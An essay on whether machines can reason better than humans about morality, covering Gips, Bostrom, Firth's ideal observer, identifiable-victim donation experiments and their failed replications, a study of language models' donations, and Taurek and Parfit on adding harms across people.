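# Whether Machines Can Reason Better Than Humans About Morality: Emotion, Numbers and Impartial Calculation

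## What it would mean for a machine to reason better about morality

Machine ethics is the study of how to build machines that weigh moral considerations when they act or give advice. Much of the work has modest aims, such as a care robot that can tell when to stop reminding a patient about her medicine. Some writers make the bolder claim that a machine could reason about morality better than people do. They argue that people tire, favour their friends and relatives, and react emotionally before they know the facts, and that a machine need have none of these faults. *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) examines six reasons that machine ethicists give for building artificial moral agents, meaning robots that reason about moral questions without a human's help in the moment. One is that such a machine would be "impartial, unemotional,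 consistent, and rational every time it made a decision", which van Wynsberghe and Robbins think is a poor reason.

Whether the claim is true depends on what "better" means, and the people who have made it did not all mean the same thing.

### Early statements of the claim

An early version comes from *Towards the Ethical Robot*, in which Gips (1991), a computer scientist at Boston College, looked for an ethical theory that a programmer could put into a robot. One candidate was utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that brings the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. It makes constant demands. A utilitarian on the way to the cinema, for example, ought to stay home and send the ticket money to an organisation that inoculates newborns. Critics say that humans cannot live this way. Gips agreed that few people do, but added that "a robot could." The advantage he had in mind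 is that a robot would follow the theory more consistently, though it would have no more insight into right and wrong than a utilitarian philosopher.

The philosopher Eric Dietrich argued in 2001 that evolution has made humans immoral and that machines could improve on them. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, who have built several programs for ethical decisions in health care, agree with a milder form of this claim. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), a collection of separate replies to van Wynsberghe and Robbins, the Andersons hold that people evolved to favour themselves and their own group, and that engineers can design a machine without that bias. The machine's advantage would be its impartiality, and it might even serve people as a role model.

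The most quoted version of the claim that machines could reason better about morality comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and it is conditional. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He wrote that it could do ethics better than human thinkers "to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit", meaning in so far as ethical questions have correct answers that reasoning and evidence can reach. He did not say how far that is. He also distinguished the quality of a machine's moral thinking from its goals, which its designers would have to choose. In one of his examples, a superintelligence's only goal is to make paperclips, and such a machine could presumably answer a moral question very well without changing that goal.

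### Two kinds of theory that a machine could follow

Gips sorted most ethical theories into consequentialist and deontological ones. A consequentialist judges an action by the situation that results from it. To reason this way a robot needs a description of the present situation, a list of possible actions, a way to predict where each action leads, and a way to score the results. Gips wrote the score as a sum over persons:

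Σ wᵢ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the pleasure, happiness or other good that person i receives, and wᵢ is the weight that person gets. Much of the disagreement among consequentialists is about the weights. An egoist gives himself a weight of 1 and everyone else 0, while an altruist gives himself 0 and everyone else a positive weight. Someone worried about justice may give more weight to people who are badly off. The classical utilitarian gives everybody the same weight. Since nobody knows the outcome of an action for certain, the utilitarian version also needs probabilities. The following sections call the result impartial calculation, which means ranking actions by the total expected benefit and harm to everyone affected, with each person's interests counted equally.

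Deontological theories judge at least some actions by the kind of action they are, regardless of their results. Immanuel Kant's test is whether a person could will the principle behind an action as a law for everyone. A lying promise fails because if everyone made promises they meant to break, nobody would believe a promise. The philosopher Bernard Gert instead offered ten rules, including not to kill, not to deceive and to keep one's promises. Rules can conflict, so they are often treated as duties that hold unless a weightier duty overrides them. Gips thought consequentialism seemed the most scientific basis for a program, but he saw a "tremendous problem of measurement" in it because nobody knows how to put different people's happiness on a scale that allows addition. He had more hope for a list of rules like Gert's, although a program would need a way to settle conflicts between them.

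Psychologists use the terms "utilitarian" and "deontological" more loosely. In their experiments, a judgement is utilitarian if it accepts harming one person to spare more people, and deontological if it refuses such a harm because of a duty or a right. A person can make either judgement without believing in the theory it is named after.

### Four abilities that come apart

"Better at moral reasoning" covers at least four abilities. Consistency means giving the same verdict on a case however it is worded, and the same verdict on cases that are alike in every morally relevant way. Impartiality means giving no one extra weight because they are nearby, loved, identified by name or similar to oneself. Noticing what matters means seeing which features of a situation bear on the decision and who is affected. Acting for the right reasons means reaching a verdict, and carrying it out, because of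 the considerations that make it right.

If a judge always ignores the interests of left-handed people, her verdicts can be consistent and still wrong. Suppose a factory asks her for permission to run at night, which would bring a right-handed neighbour 3 units of benefit through a job there and a left-handed neighbour 5 units of harm through lost sleep. With equal weights, the total is −2 and the answer is no. The judge gives left-handed people a weight of zero, gets +3, and says yes. She says yes again when a lawyer rewords the application and when it comes back next year, so a test that only checks her verdicts against one another would not detect the error.

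If two neighbours differ only in handedness, consistency requires the left-handed judge to treat them alike only if handedness is morally irrelevant, which she denies. That premise has to come from outside the definition of consistency. Tests on machines have the same limit. Without taking a moral position, a researcher can check only whether a machine's answers stay stable when questions are reworded or repeated, and the left-handed judge would pass that test.

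Even if her weights were corrected so that everyone counted equally, she would still miss some harms if she could see only financial loss. If a landlord humiliated a tenant, or a son broke a promise to his dying father, she would enter the harm as zero, and equal weights would not change that. She may also leave out some of those affected, even if she weighs everyone she includes equally. Gips listed groups whose standing as persons has been in question at one time or another, from women and foreigners to whales and robots.

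Suppose finally that she sees everything and weighs it fairly, but only because an inspector is in the room. Her verdicts will be right only until the inspector leaves. The philosopher James Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, thought that robots might one day act on their own ethical understanding, at least in limited situations, and not merely in line with ethics. A cash machine that dispenses the correct amount behaves as an honest teller would, but it falls well short of this because honesty has no part in how it works.

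Impartiality is the ability whose value philosophers dispute most. Gips asked whether his readers would sacrifice a close family member so that two strangers in a distant country could live. Many people would refuse, and many of them would think something was wrong with a parent who agreed. If they are right, giving everyone equal weight is sometimes a moral mistake, and a machine that always does so would be worse than a good parent in those cases.

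### The ideal observer

People who say that a machine would reason better about morality usually have a standard in mind, even if they do not name it. In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth described something close to it, the ideal observer, and proposed that an action is right if such an observer would approve of it. A reference page of EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, lists the observer's six characteristics: it knows all the nonmoral facts, it is "omnipercipient", disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, and it is otherwise normal. Without the restriction to nonmoral facts, the theory would be circular, because it would define the right action as whatever is approved by someone who already knows which action is right. Kawall traces the idea from David Hume and Adam Smith to Richard Brandt and R. M. Hare, who called his version of the observer the archangel.

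Firth's ideal observer resembles the machine in the claim because it is well informed, disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. But two of Firth's other characteristics tend to be left out of the comparison. The first is omnipercipience, which means that the observer pictures every fact and every consequence as vividly as if it were present. It would picture each of a million deaths as vividly as a death in the next room. The observer therefore avoids numbness to large numbers by perceiving more, whereas a calculating machine would avoid it by leaving feeling out. The second is that the observer is otherwise normal, meaning that it has ordinary human reactions once partiality and ignorance are gone. Firth used "dispassionate" to mean free of emotions aimed at particular people, such as jealousy and personal hatred. A spreadsheet is also free of those emotions, but it has no reactions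 for a theory of rightness to use.

Some philosophers would give the ideal observer more feeling. Rankin (2010), in *A Substantive Revision to Firth's Ideal Observer Theory*, argues that the being whose reaction settles moral questions should be passionate, partly because passion supplies a motive to act. This bears on the fourth ability more than on the others, because an observer may approve of a rescue without being moved to attempt it.

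### What "better" can mean

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that a machine can be better only by some standard of moral truth. Its builders must therefore assume that moral truths exist and that people can know them, but every theory of how people could know them faces serious objections. They add that consistency is a public good only if the moral truths are known beforehand. In their example, an autonomous car drives off a cliff and kills its one passenger to save five people in another car, and if that choice is wrong, making it every time is no virtue.

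Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, answer that nobody needs to settle the nature of moral truth first. Their example is also a car, which must either hit a tree and kill its occupant or carry on and kill a child. A human driver has only a split second and acts on instinct. The car has time to take the moral considerations into account, and it is morally better to do so before a life-and-death decision. This reply removes the need for moral realism, the view that moral facts hold whatever anyone thinks or feels, but it still requires a standard, because an explicit calculation improves on a reflex only if it includes the right things. Formosa and Ryan themselves call it simplistic for a car to just count pedestrians and steer for the emptier lane.

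In his part of the reply by Poulsen and colleagues, the philosopher Alejandro Rosas argues more practically that machines can start from a minimal body of shared moral knowledge, since few people would dismiss the declaration of human rights as a fiction. The Andersons add that machines should not act on their own where no consensus exists. Together these proposals make a reasonable policy for building robots, but they narrow the claim that machines could reason better than humans about morality. On matters everyone agrees about, people usually fail because they are tempted rather than because they reason badly. Rosas makes a similar point when he hopes for a machine that knows the same norms as we do but lacks the selfishness that makes us break them.

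For contested questions, the theory of what morality is does matter. If moral realists are right, "better" means that more of the machine's answers are true, as it would in astronomy. Bostrom's conditional fits this view easily. But while astronomers can check a predicted eclipse by observation, nobody can look up the answer to a moral question. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins say that if a machine found a moral truth no one had thought of, people would have to accept it on faith. That is a little too strong, because the machine might give an argument that people could follow step by step. They could then accept the conclusion because of the argument, with little need to rely on the machine's reputation.

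If morality is constructed from human attitudes, for instance from what an ideal observer would approve of, reasoning "better" means getting closer to what people would approve of under the right conditions. Bostrom describes asking a superintelligence to estimate how we would have judged some outcome if we had thought about it very long and carefully, with more memory and intelligence than we have. A machine might become very good at predicting these judgments, but it would do badly if it discarded all human feelings as noise, because they are part of the evidence. If different people's attitudes would not converge however long they thought, there is no single answer to predict, and someone has to decide whose attitudes count.

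Non-cognitivists hold that moral sentences express attitudes rather than state facts. Someone who says that cruelty is wrong is expressing an attitude against cruelty. On this view no moral answer is more accurate than another, though people can still criticise an attitude for resting on a false belief about the world or for clashing with the holder's other attitudes. A machine could help people find and correct both problems. Calling the machine's moral outlook better than ours would express approval of it. A machine without attitudes would have nothing to express, so its moral sentences would be moral only in form. Error theorists think that moral sentences are meant to state facts but that none of them is true, so they have to reject the claim that a machine's moral outlook is better than ours.

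Consistency and a good grasp of the nonmoral facts are worth having on nearly all of these views, which may be why the claim sounds plausible in those terms. But impartiality and noticing what matters depend on a moral premise about who and what counts.

Some philosophers think moral judgement requires emotion, and van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out that an unemotional machine would then be at a disadvantage. Formosa and Ryan reply that emotions may be essential to good human decisions without being essential to good decisions as such. The disagreement depends on whether people could notice what matters without feeling anything, which is partly an empirical question. Another objection is that people who hand their moral decisions to machines may lose the skill of making them. Formosa and Ryan take this seriously but think it would be perverse to refuse better decisions just so we can keep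 making worse ones. Even if the worry is sound, it is a reason to avoid relying on such machines and doesn't settle whether they reason better.

Machine ethicists disagree about whether machines can reason better than people about morality. In the same joint reply, the philosopher Erica Neely expects machines to be no better or worse than people at moral thinking, except that they may be better at keeping all the factors in mind. Alan Winfield, who builds robots that follow simple ethical rules, calls it a fallacy that a robot can resolve ethical dilemmas better than humans. He was talking about machines whose ethics took up a few lines of code. Ronald Arkin's proposal for a robot soldier also relied on rules that engineers would write. The systems people now ask for moral advice work differently.

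### How a language model produces a moral answer

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue it, and usually trained further to give answers people prefer. The first stage adjusts billions of numbers in a neural network until it predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, as well as possible. The text includes sermons, court judgments, advice columns and many arguments about euthanasia. In the second stage, developers train the network on sample answers and on comparisons in which people, or another model working from written principles, mark which of two answers is preferable. When a user asks whether to report a colleague for stealing, the network uses the question and the rest of the conversation to compute a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Many models write out intermediate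 reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. No one enters a weight for each person affected by the decision. This approach is closest to one that Gips mentioned only in passing. He remarked that Aristotle's ethics, in which people become just by practising just acts, suits neural networks because they too learn by training and not from abstract theory.

This method doesn't guarantee any of the four abilities. The exact wording of a question is part of the input, so rewording it can change the verdict. Any partiality in the text or the ratings can carry over into the answers. A fluent paragraph about loyalty and theft may come from something like an assessment of the case, or it may appear because such paragraphs tend to follow such questions.

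Haas and colleagues, writing in *Nature* in February 2026, distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. Researchers cannot tell the two apart from a single answer, but they can begin to by altering the case. Suppose a model advises someone to go to a friend's wedding because he promised to. If the promise produced the advice, the advice should change when the friend releases him from the promise and stay the same when only the friend's name changes.

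## One death and a million deaths: the experiments on identified victims

People who distrust emotion in moral judgement like to quote the line "A single death is a tragedy; a million deaths is a statistic." They usually credit it to Joseph Stalin, but nobody has found good evidence that he said it. According to *A Single Death Is a Tragedy; A Million Deaths Is a Statistic*, by the quotation-tracing website Quote Investigator, the earliest known link to him is a Leonard Lyons column in the Washington Post from January 1947. In Lyons's story, Stalin interrupts an official who is listing the numbers of the dead at a meeting of Soviet commissars about the famine in Ukraine. Nobody knows where Lyons got the story, and Quote Investigator calls it weak support. WIST, an online collection of quotations, points to a different story in David McCullough's *Truman* (1992), in which Stalin is speaking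 to Winston Churchill in Tehran about the casualties of opening a second front in France too early. In that version, the quotation refers to thousands of deaths instead of a million.

The German satirist Kurt Tucholsky had printed the joke long before Lyons's column. In a mailing-list post, Goranson (2016) traced it to a piece by Tucholsky in the Berlin newspaper *Vossische Zeitung* of 23 August 1925. In the piece, a diplomat from the French foreign ministry says he can't find war so terrible. The death of one man is a catastrophe, he explains, but a hundred thousand deaths, "that is a statistic!"

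The line can be a remark about psychology, meaning that our feelings do not grow with the number of the dead. A writer in *The Blast*, an anarchist paper in California, made that remark in 1916 after comparing one New York child who died of hunger with a million famine deaths in China: "the mind is unable to grasp a suffering in the gross." It can also be a criticism, meaning that a million deaths are far worse than one and that people who feel otherwise are making a mistake. Tucholsky's joke needs readers who think so. The diplomat himself means something else, that large numbers of deaths are nothing to be troubled about. (Some philosophers also deny that numbers should settle whom to save, for much better reasons than his, and the next section is about them.)

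Experiments can test only the psychological claim. They can show whether donors give more to help one hungry girl than to relieve a famine, but calling that a mistake requires a moral premise.

### Rokia and the food shortage

In the 1960s the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that societies will spend more to save a known person in danger than to save anonymous people, whom he called statistical lives. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, describe his intuition that identified victims are special in a way that makes us react to them more emotionally. The result is what psychologists call the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to give more to one named, described person than to a group described by statistics.

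Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) ran the best-known experiments on identified victims, reported in *Sympathy and callousness*. They paid people on a Pennsylvania campus $5 to fill in a survey about technology, then gave each person a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. Some letters had a photograph and a short description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali. Others had figures about food shortages in several African countries, for example that more than three million children were affected in Malawi. Participants sealed any donation in an envelope, and the charity received the money.

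In the first experiment, half of the 121 participants began by reading a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific people than to statistics. Its example was Baby Jessica, a child who fell into a well in Texas and for whom the public sent over $700,000. Among participants who had not read the lesson, the average gift was $2.83 after the letter about Rokia and $1.17 after the letter with the figures. Among those who had read it, the averages were $1.36 and $1.26. The lesson almost closed the gap by lowering the gifts to Rokia, and the average gift across both letters fell from $2.00 to $1.31.

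A participant might have taken the lesson as a hint that people give too much to named victims. Small and colleagues checked this with 99 more people. Half read the lesson with its original emphasis, and half read a version that stressed how weakly people react to statistics. The gifts did not differ reliably between the two versions. In another experiment, with 159 people, they left out the lesson and put the figures next to Rokia's photograph. Rokia alone raised $2.38, the figures alone raised $1.14, and the two together raised $1.43. People gave less to Rokia when they were also told that millions of others were hungry.

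Lee-Robbins and Adar (2026), in *Evaluating Affective Objectives*, found something similar with short videos about a humanitarian crisis. Viewers who could donate money gave the most after seeing photographs and stories of individuals, and the least after a video that mixed such stories with charts.

The last experiment by Small and colleagues is the one people cite for the claim that calculation makes us callous. Before reading the letter, 165 participants did a warm-up task. Some solved problems such as how far an object moving at five feet per minute travels in 360 seconds, while others wrote down what they felt on hearing words such as "baby". Those who had done arithmetic then gave Rokia $1.19, and those who had thought about feelings gave her $2.34. Both groups gave about $1.50 to the many. Since everyone did one of the two tasks, the experiment cannot show whether the arithmetic lowered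 the gifts to Rokia or the questions about feelings raised them. The arithmetic also had nothing to do with hunger, and nobody in any of these experiments had to work out what a dollar would do for Rokia or for Malawi. The experiments therefore tested how an analytical frame of mind affects sympathy, and did not test impartial calculation.

Even the claim about sympathy is less certain than the title suggests. Small and colleagues asked participants in the first experiment how upset, touched and sympathetic they were, and the answers did not differ reliably between the two letters. But feelings and gifts were more closely correlated among people who read about Rokia without the lesson (0.55) than among everyone else (0.33 to 0.39). So people may have felt much the same about both letters and relied on the feeling more when there was a single child to help.

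Small and colleagues say that there is no correct amount for a person to give, so nobody can show that Rokia got too much or the others too little. The bias is only that people care inconsistently. The lesson worked by that standard, because it made the donors as consistent as the judge in the previous section who always ignored left-handed people, but hungry children received less money as a result. Small and colleagues write that "insight, in this situation, seems to breed callousness". They also suggest that a distorted preference for identified victims may be the best that charities can get, because without a Rokia many people might have little impulse to give at all.

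They don't think deliberation always has this effect. If people feel little sympathy at the start, thinking may lead them to help more. They cite an experiment by Skitka and colleagues (2002) in which participants decided which AIDS patients deserved subsidised drugs. When a second task took up part of their attention, both liberals and conservatives gave less to patients they blamed for their infection. Without the second task, liberals treated blamed and blameless patients equally, but conservatives still gave less to those they blamed. Deliberation made the liberals more generous, probably partly because they already had a principle to apply.

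### One child, two children, eight children

The letter about Rokia differed from the letter with the figures in several ways, because it gave a name and a face and was about only one person. Other experimenters have tried to test the effects of these features separately.

Small and Loewenstein largely isolated the effect of knowing that a victim has already been chosen. They asked people to donate to Habitat for Humanity, which builds houses for families in need, and told them either that the family "has been selected" or that it "will be selected". Neither group learned which family it was, but people gave more if the family had already been selected. It is hard to think of a moral reason why the timing should matter.

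Kogut and Ritov (2005) separately varied how many victims there were and whether they were identified. Their participants read about one sick child or a group of eight, with or without names, ages and photographs. Identification raised contributions for a single child but had little effect on contributions for the eight. A single identified child also caused more distress than an identified group, and the distress accounted for part of the difference in contributions. Small (2010) points out that emotion can therefore decrease as the number of victims rises, even when all of them have names and faces. When Kogut and Ritov showed people the single child and the group side by side, the preference for the single child disappeared, but people gave less on average than those who had seen only one of the two appeals.

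Västfjäll and colleagues (2014) found that the decline can begin with the second child. According to Lee-Robbins and Adar, people gave less when they saw Rokia with a boy named Moussa than when they saw Rokia alone. Raiyan (2026) adds in *Narrative over Numbers* that Västfjäll and colleagues also recorded the activity of a muscle used in smiling. Both the muscle activity and the positive feeling participants reported decreased as the number of children went from one to two to eight. Västfjäll and colleagues named the pattern compassion fade.

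A related pattern, psychophysical numbing, depends on how many people cannot be saved. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues (1997) asked about programmes that would save the same number of lives in larger or smaller populations at risk. *Numbing or sensitization?*, by Ziano, Xiao and colleagues, summarises the choice as saving 4,500 lives out of 11,000 or 4,500 out of 250,000. Participants in the 1997 study preferred the programme for the smaller population. It would save 41 per cent of that population, compared with less than 2 per cent of the larger one, and the percentage seems to have influenced people more than the number of lives saved.

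Calling this preference a mistake requires only a modest moral premise, stated in *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation*, that knowing about people who cannot be helped should not make anyone less willing to help those who can be. Someone can accept that without believing that harms to different people add up, because both programmes save the same number of lives. The same sensitivity to percentages may explain part of the identifiable victim effect. Baby Jessica was the only child in the well, so rescuing her meant saving 100 per cent of the victims. Small and Loewenstein doubt that this is the whole explanation, and their experiment with Habitat for Humanity supports their doubt, since it involved one family in both conditions.

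### How large the effect is

Lee and Feeley (2016) combined 41 results from 22 experiments on the identifiable victim effect, expressing each as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. The combined d was about 0.10 for a single identified victim and close to zero for identified groups. The first experiment with Rokia had a d of roughly 0.9. If gifts vary as much as they did in that experiment, a d of 0.10 is a difference of about 20 cents out of $5. An experimenter needs about 1,600 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting so small a difference, and Small and colleagues had about 30 in each.

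Maier, Wong and Feldman then repeated the work on Rokia with a much larger sample and a preregistered analysis plan. They found that identifying the victim had no effect on how much people said they would give. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, the entry for the original experiments in a database of replications, lists this attempt as failed. Identification explained none of the variation in these amounts, and the upper end of the confidence interval was 0.3 per cent. Maier and colleagues also reanalysed the earlier literature and found signs of publication bias, which arises when journals publish striking results and leave out disappointing ones.

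In *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) also failed to replicate Kogut and Ritov's finding. The combination of being single and being identified accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in contributions in the original experiment, but for none when they repeated it online with 2,003 Americans.

These replications used hypothetical money, while the people who read about Rokia on campus had five real dollar bills. People may be more even-handed when giving costs them nothing. But that would not explain the failure to replicate Kogut and Ritov's result, because the experiment that Majumder and colleagues repeated also used hypothetical money. Lee-Robbins and Adar did find that people gave more after stories about individuals when the donations were real. Most likely, the average effect is small and the famous experiments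 exaggerated it. An appeal that combines a good photograph with a real chance to give may still have a larger effect than an online questionnaire.

This makes one of the standard examples of human irrationality, used to argue that machines could reason better about morality, weaker than people assume, but it doesn't mean that people respond well to numbers. In the version by Majumder and colleagues, a drug costing $500,000 would save either one child or all eight. Participants gave about the same in both cases, although someone comparing what a donation achieves would give more when the same sum saves eight lives. They didn't favour the single child, but they also showed no extra concern for the other seven, which is roughly what the writer in *The Blast* had said about people in 1916.

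### Sixteen language models and five imaginary dollars

A language model might do no better than people, even though it has no distress to be overwhelmed by, because the human writing it learned from includes charity appeals. Raiyan tested 16 models from nine companies in March and April 2026 and collected 51,955 usable answers in ten experiments. Each prompt presented the model as someone who had just earned $5 for completing a survey and could donate any part of the money. The texts about Rokia and the food shortages came from Small and colleagues.

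In the basic experiment, the average gift was $4.06 to an identified child and $3.79 to the many, a d of 0.223. Raiyan concludes that the effect in language models is about twice the human average of 0.10. The comparison is unreliable because d depends on how much the answers vary, and a model often gives almost the same answer every time. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, gave the identified child five cents less than the many, which gives a d of −0.30. The models' average gap was 27 cents, close to the roughly 20 cents that Lee and Feeley's estimate implies for people.

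The models also varied widely around the average. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, favoured the identified child most strongly, giving $4.36 to the child and $3.18 to the many (d = 1.56). OpenAI's GPT-5.2 favoured the many most strongly, giving them $3.95 and the child $3.27 (d = −0.85). Eight models clearly favoured the identified child, two clearly favoured the many, and the rest showed no reliable difference. Two of the models with no reliable difference gave the full $5 every time, so the test could not detect a preference in them.

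Some models did not have a stable preference. Raiyan ran every question at two settings of temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. With almost no randomness, GPT-5.2 favoured the identified child (d = 0.44), and with more randomness it strongly favoured the many (d = −1.57). GPT-OSS-120B, another OpenAI model, switched in the opposite direction, from −0.39 to 2.64. Temperature is morally irrelevant, so these reversals are inconsistent, and they make it hard to say which answer is the model's own. The average gifts Raiyan lists for each temperature also don't match those in his main results. For the identified child, they are between $3.52 and $3.62, while the main results give $4.06. The figure of 0.223 is therefore only approximate.

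Raiyan suspects that training on human preferences strengthens the effect, because people reward answers that sound empathetic. His best evidence is Meta's LLaMA 3 70B, whose d rose from 0.47 before such training to 1.38 afterwards. He grants that the two versions may differ in other ways, and no other pair allows a clean comparison. The smaller LLaMA often failed to answer in the required format before training and gave $5 every time afterwards. But GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 also went through extensive preference training, and neither favoured the identified child overall.

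Several other results resemble the human ones. A model gave more to Rokia after questions about feelings ($3.35) than after arithmetic ($2.84), while the warm-up made little difference to how much it gave to the many. On average, one hungry child received $3.29 and three million received $2.38. Raiyan says a rational giver would give more as the number of victims rises, but $5 buys the same amount of food in a large famine as in a small one, so an impartial donor who cares about what the money does could reasonably give the same amount each time. It is harder to see why she would give less. When Raiyan asked the models to divide $5 between Rokia and a general fund for millions, they gave Rokia $2.47 and the fund $1.28, and kept the rest. Nearness also had a small effect. A described American girl received $4.08 and a described girl from Mali $3.80, though a single model accounted for much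 of the difference.

Raiyan describes his result as a close replication of Small and colleagues, but the lesson about Baby Jessica affected models and people differently. In people, it lowered gifts to Rokia and nearly closed the gap between gifts to her and gifts to the many. In the models, it did not change gifts to the identified child but lowered gifts to the many by 18 cents, so the gap widened from 36 cents to 54. The models could nearly always define the identifiable victim effect when Raiyan asked them about it, but this knowledge did not improve their allocations.

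### When the prompt asks for calculation

The chain-of-thought experiment matters most for the claim about machines. Raiyan asked the models the same questions under four conditions. In one, he added no instruction about reasoning. In the other three, he asked them to think step by step about the situation in general, about the victims' feelings, or about how to do the most good per dollar (the condition he calls utilitarian).

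| Instruction | Identified child | The many | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $2.83 | 0.15 |
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | $3.26 | $2.84 | 0.41 |
| Reasoning about the victims' feelings | $3.51 | $3.22 | 0.28 |
| Utilitarian reasoning | $3.15 | $3.23 | −0.05 |

Ordinary reasoning nearly tripled the effect, and the utilitarian instruction removed it, leaving a difference of eight cents in favour of the many that could easily be chance. Unlike the lesson that Small and colleagues gave their donors, the instruction did not reduce donations. The many received 40 cents more than they did without any instruction, and the identified child received a little more.

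Raiyan suggests that the rise under ordinary reasoning happens because each sympathetic sentence a model writes about Rokia makes the next one more sympathetic. He has not analysed the models' written reasoning, and he says the explanation still needs testing. A simpler possibility is that the models looked for impact and found it in the text about Rokia, as a careful human reader would. The ordinary instruction asked about the impact of the donation, how many people it could help and the most effective use of the money. The text about Rokia answers some of this by saying that a gift will help to feed and educate her and will change her life for the better. The text about the food shortages describes only the need.

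The prompts raise two further doubts. In every experiment except the first, Raiyan told the models that they were participants in a study and should answer "as a person would". A model that gives more to Rokia under that instruction may be predicting what people would do, possibly with the help of textbook accounts of this experiment, so we learn little from its answer about how it would advise a charity. The answer form also began with the donation and ended with the reasoning, so a model that followed it exactly would have named a sum before reasoning. For such a model, Raiyan measured only the effect of certain words in the prompt. Raiyan lists the lack of any real cost among the limitations, and he leaves open whether the answers reflect stable preferences or just a conventional way of writing about generosity.

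Suppose the result holds up anyway, and models show the effect unless someone tells them to calculate. Such a model can follow an instruction to be impartial, which is useful, and Raiyan sensibly recommends that organisations include one in their prompts. But the person who writes the instruction has already decided to judge the options by the good done per dollar. If she had asked about the victims' feelings, the model would have followed that instruction too. The experiment doesn't show that a model can recognise by itself that Rokia's name and photograph are poor reasons to give her more. In the terms of the previous section, the utilitarian instruction improves moral performance, if equal treatment is the right answer, but that improvement isn't evidence for or against moral competence.

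It is also doubtful that the models calculated. The utilitarian instruction was to consider the expected number of lives saved per dollar, but neither text contained a price or a survival rate. A model could have supplied figures from memory, or it could have recognised the type of question and written the usual answer. Researchers could find out which by adding the missing numbers. If a prompt stated that $5 feeds one child for a week in Mali and three in Malawi, a calculating model should favour Malawi, switch to Mali if the figures are swapped, and give the same answer if Rokia's name is changed.

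The amounts given to the many are a reason not to give calculation too much credit. In Raiyan's data, the models gave the many $3.23 when told to think about cost-effectiveness and $3.22 when told to think about the victims' feelings and daily lives. Nearly all of the difference between the two instructions lies in the gifts to the identified child. The instruction about feelings very roughly approximates how vividly Firth's ideal observer pictures every death, and it helped the many about as much as the instruction to calculate.

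## Whether harms to different people add up

Impartial calculation ranks actions by a total, so it depends on aggregation, which means adding different people's harms or benefits into one figure. Gips worried that nobody can measure happiness on a scale that allows addition. Some philosophers object to the addition itself, even if every harm could be measured exactly.

### Five people, one person and a coin

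The philosopher John Taurek made the most radical version of this objection in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), using a case he took from Philippa Foot. Someone owns a supply of a drug, and six people will die without it. One of them, David, needs the whole supply, while each of the other five needs only a fifth. Taurek thinks the owner has no duty to save the five. Most people think the owner ought to save them, special circumstances aside, because five deaths are worse than one.

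Taurek first supposes that David is the drug owner's friend and the five are strangers. He thinks the owner is allowed to save David, and he expects many readers to agree. Yet liking someone, he argues, is a weak excuse for escaping a serious obligation. If the five had a contract for the drug, the owner would have to hand it over however much he liked David. Taurek concludes that if the owner is allowed to save David merely because he likes him, he never had a duty to save the five.

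Taurek next supposes that the drug belongs to David himself, to answer readers who think the owner would be wrong to favour a friend. Few people would demand that David die for five strangers. If someone told him that their deaths would be worse than his, he could ask, "Worse for whom?" Taurek thinks that anyone who calls one outcome simply worse than another must also think that people ought to prefer the better one. David would then have to prefer his own death, but Taurek sees nothing morally deficient in David's wanting to live. If David may keep the drug, another owner may take his side and give it to him.

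A defender of the five can still say that their losses add up to more than David's. Taurek answers that each of the five loses one life, and that this loss is no greater because four others die too. Similarly, many people's minor headaches do not add up to a migraine for anyone. If he were rescuing objects from a fire, he would add up their value, because five equally valuable objects are together worth five times as much to him as one. But he cares about a person's loss because of what it means to that person, and no one suffers all five losses.

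An owner who cares equally about six strangers therefore has no reason to prefer either group. Taurek would toss a coin to give each person an even chance, and he would do the same if the choice were between fifty people and one. On average, three of the six would survive the toss, while five would survive if the owner saved the larger group. Muñoz (2024) points out in *Each Counts for One* that Taurek says only what he himself would do. Taurek doesn't think everyone must toss a coin, and he doesn't object to an owner who chooses to save the five.

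### Parfit's reply

Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, agreed that people may give some priority to themselves but denied that a stranger may give them the same priority. Suppose a man can save either his own arm or another person's life. Perhaps he may save his arm, but a bystander who would lose nothing either way ought to save the life. Taurek had said that even the bystander may choose the arm, and Parfit could think of nobody else who held that view. The same reasoning applies to friendship, at least when the owner loves the friend, because the friend's death would be a heavy loss to the owner that someone disinterested would not suffer. It also explains how David can prefer the worse outcome without being morally deficient, because he would die in the better one.

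Parfit then turned to the claim that nobody suffers the sum. A person who has fifty headaches over a year suffers more than if she had one, and the fifty may be worse for her than a single migraine, even though she never feels them all at once. Parfit thinks there is about as much suffering when fifty people have one of these headaches each as when one person has all fifty. He quotes C. S. Lewis, who had argued that there is no more pain when two people have a toothache than when one does, since no one feels both. Parfit suspects that Lewis confused a factual claim with a moral one. There is more pain when more people are in pain. Someone can still hold that the extra pain doesn't make the outcome worse, but the fact that no single person feels it all doesn't establish that.

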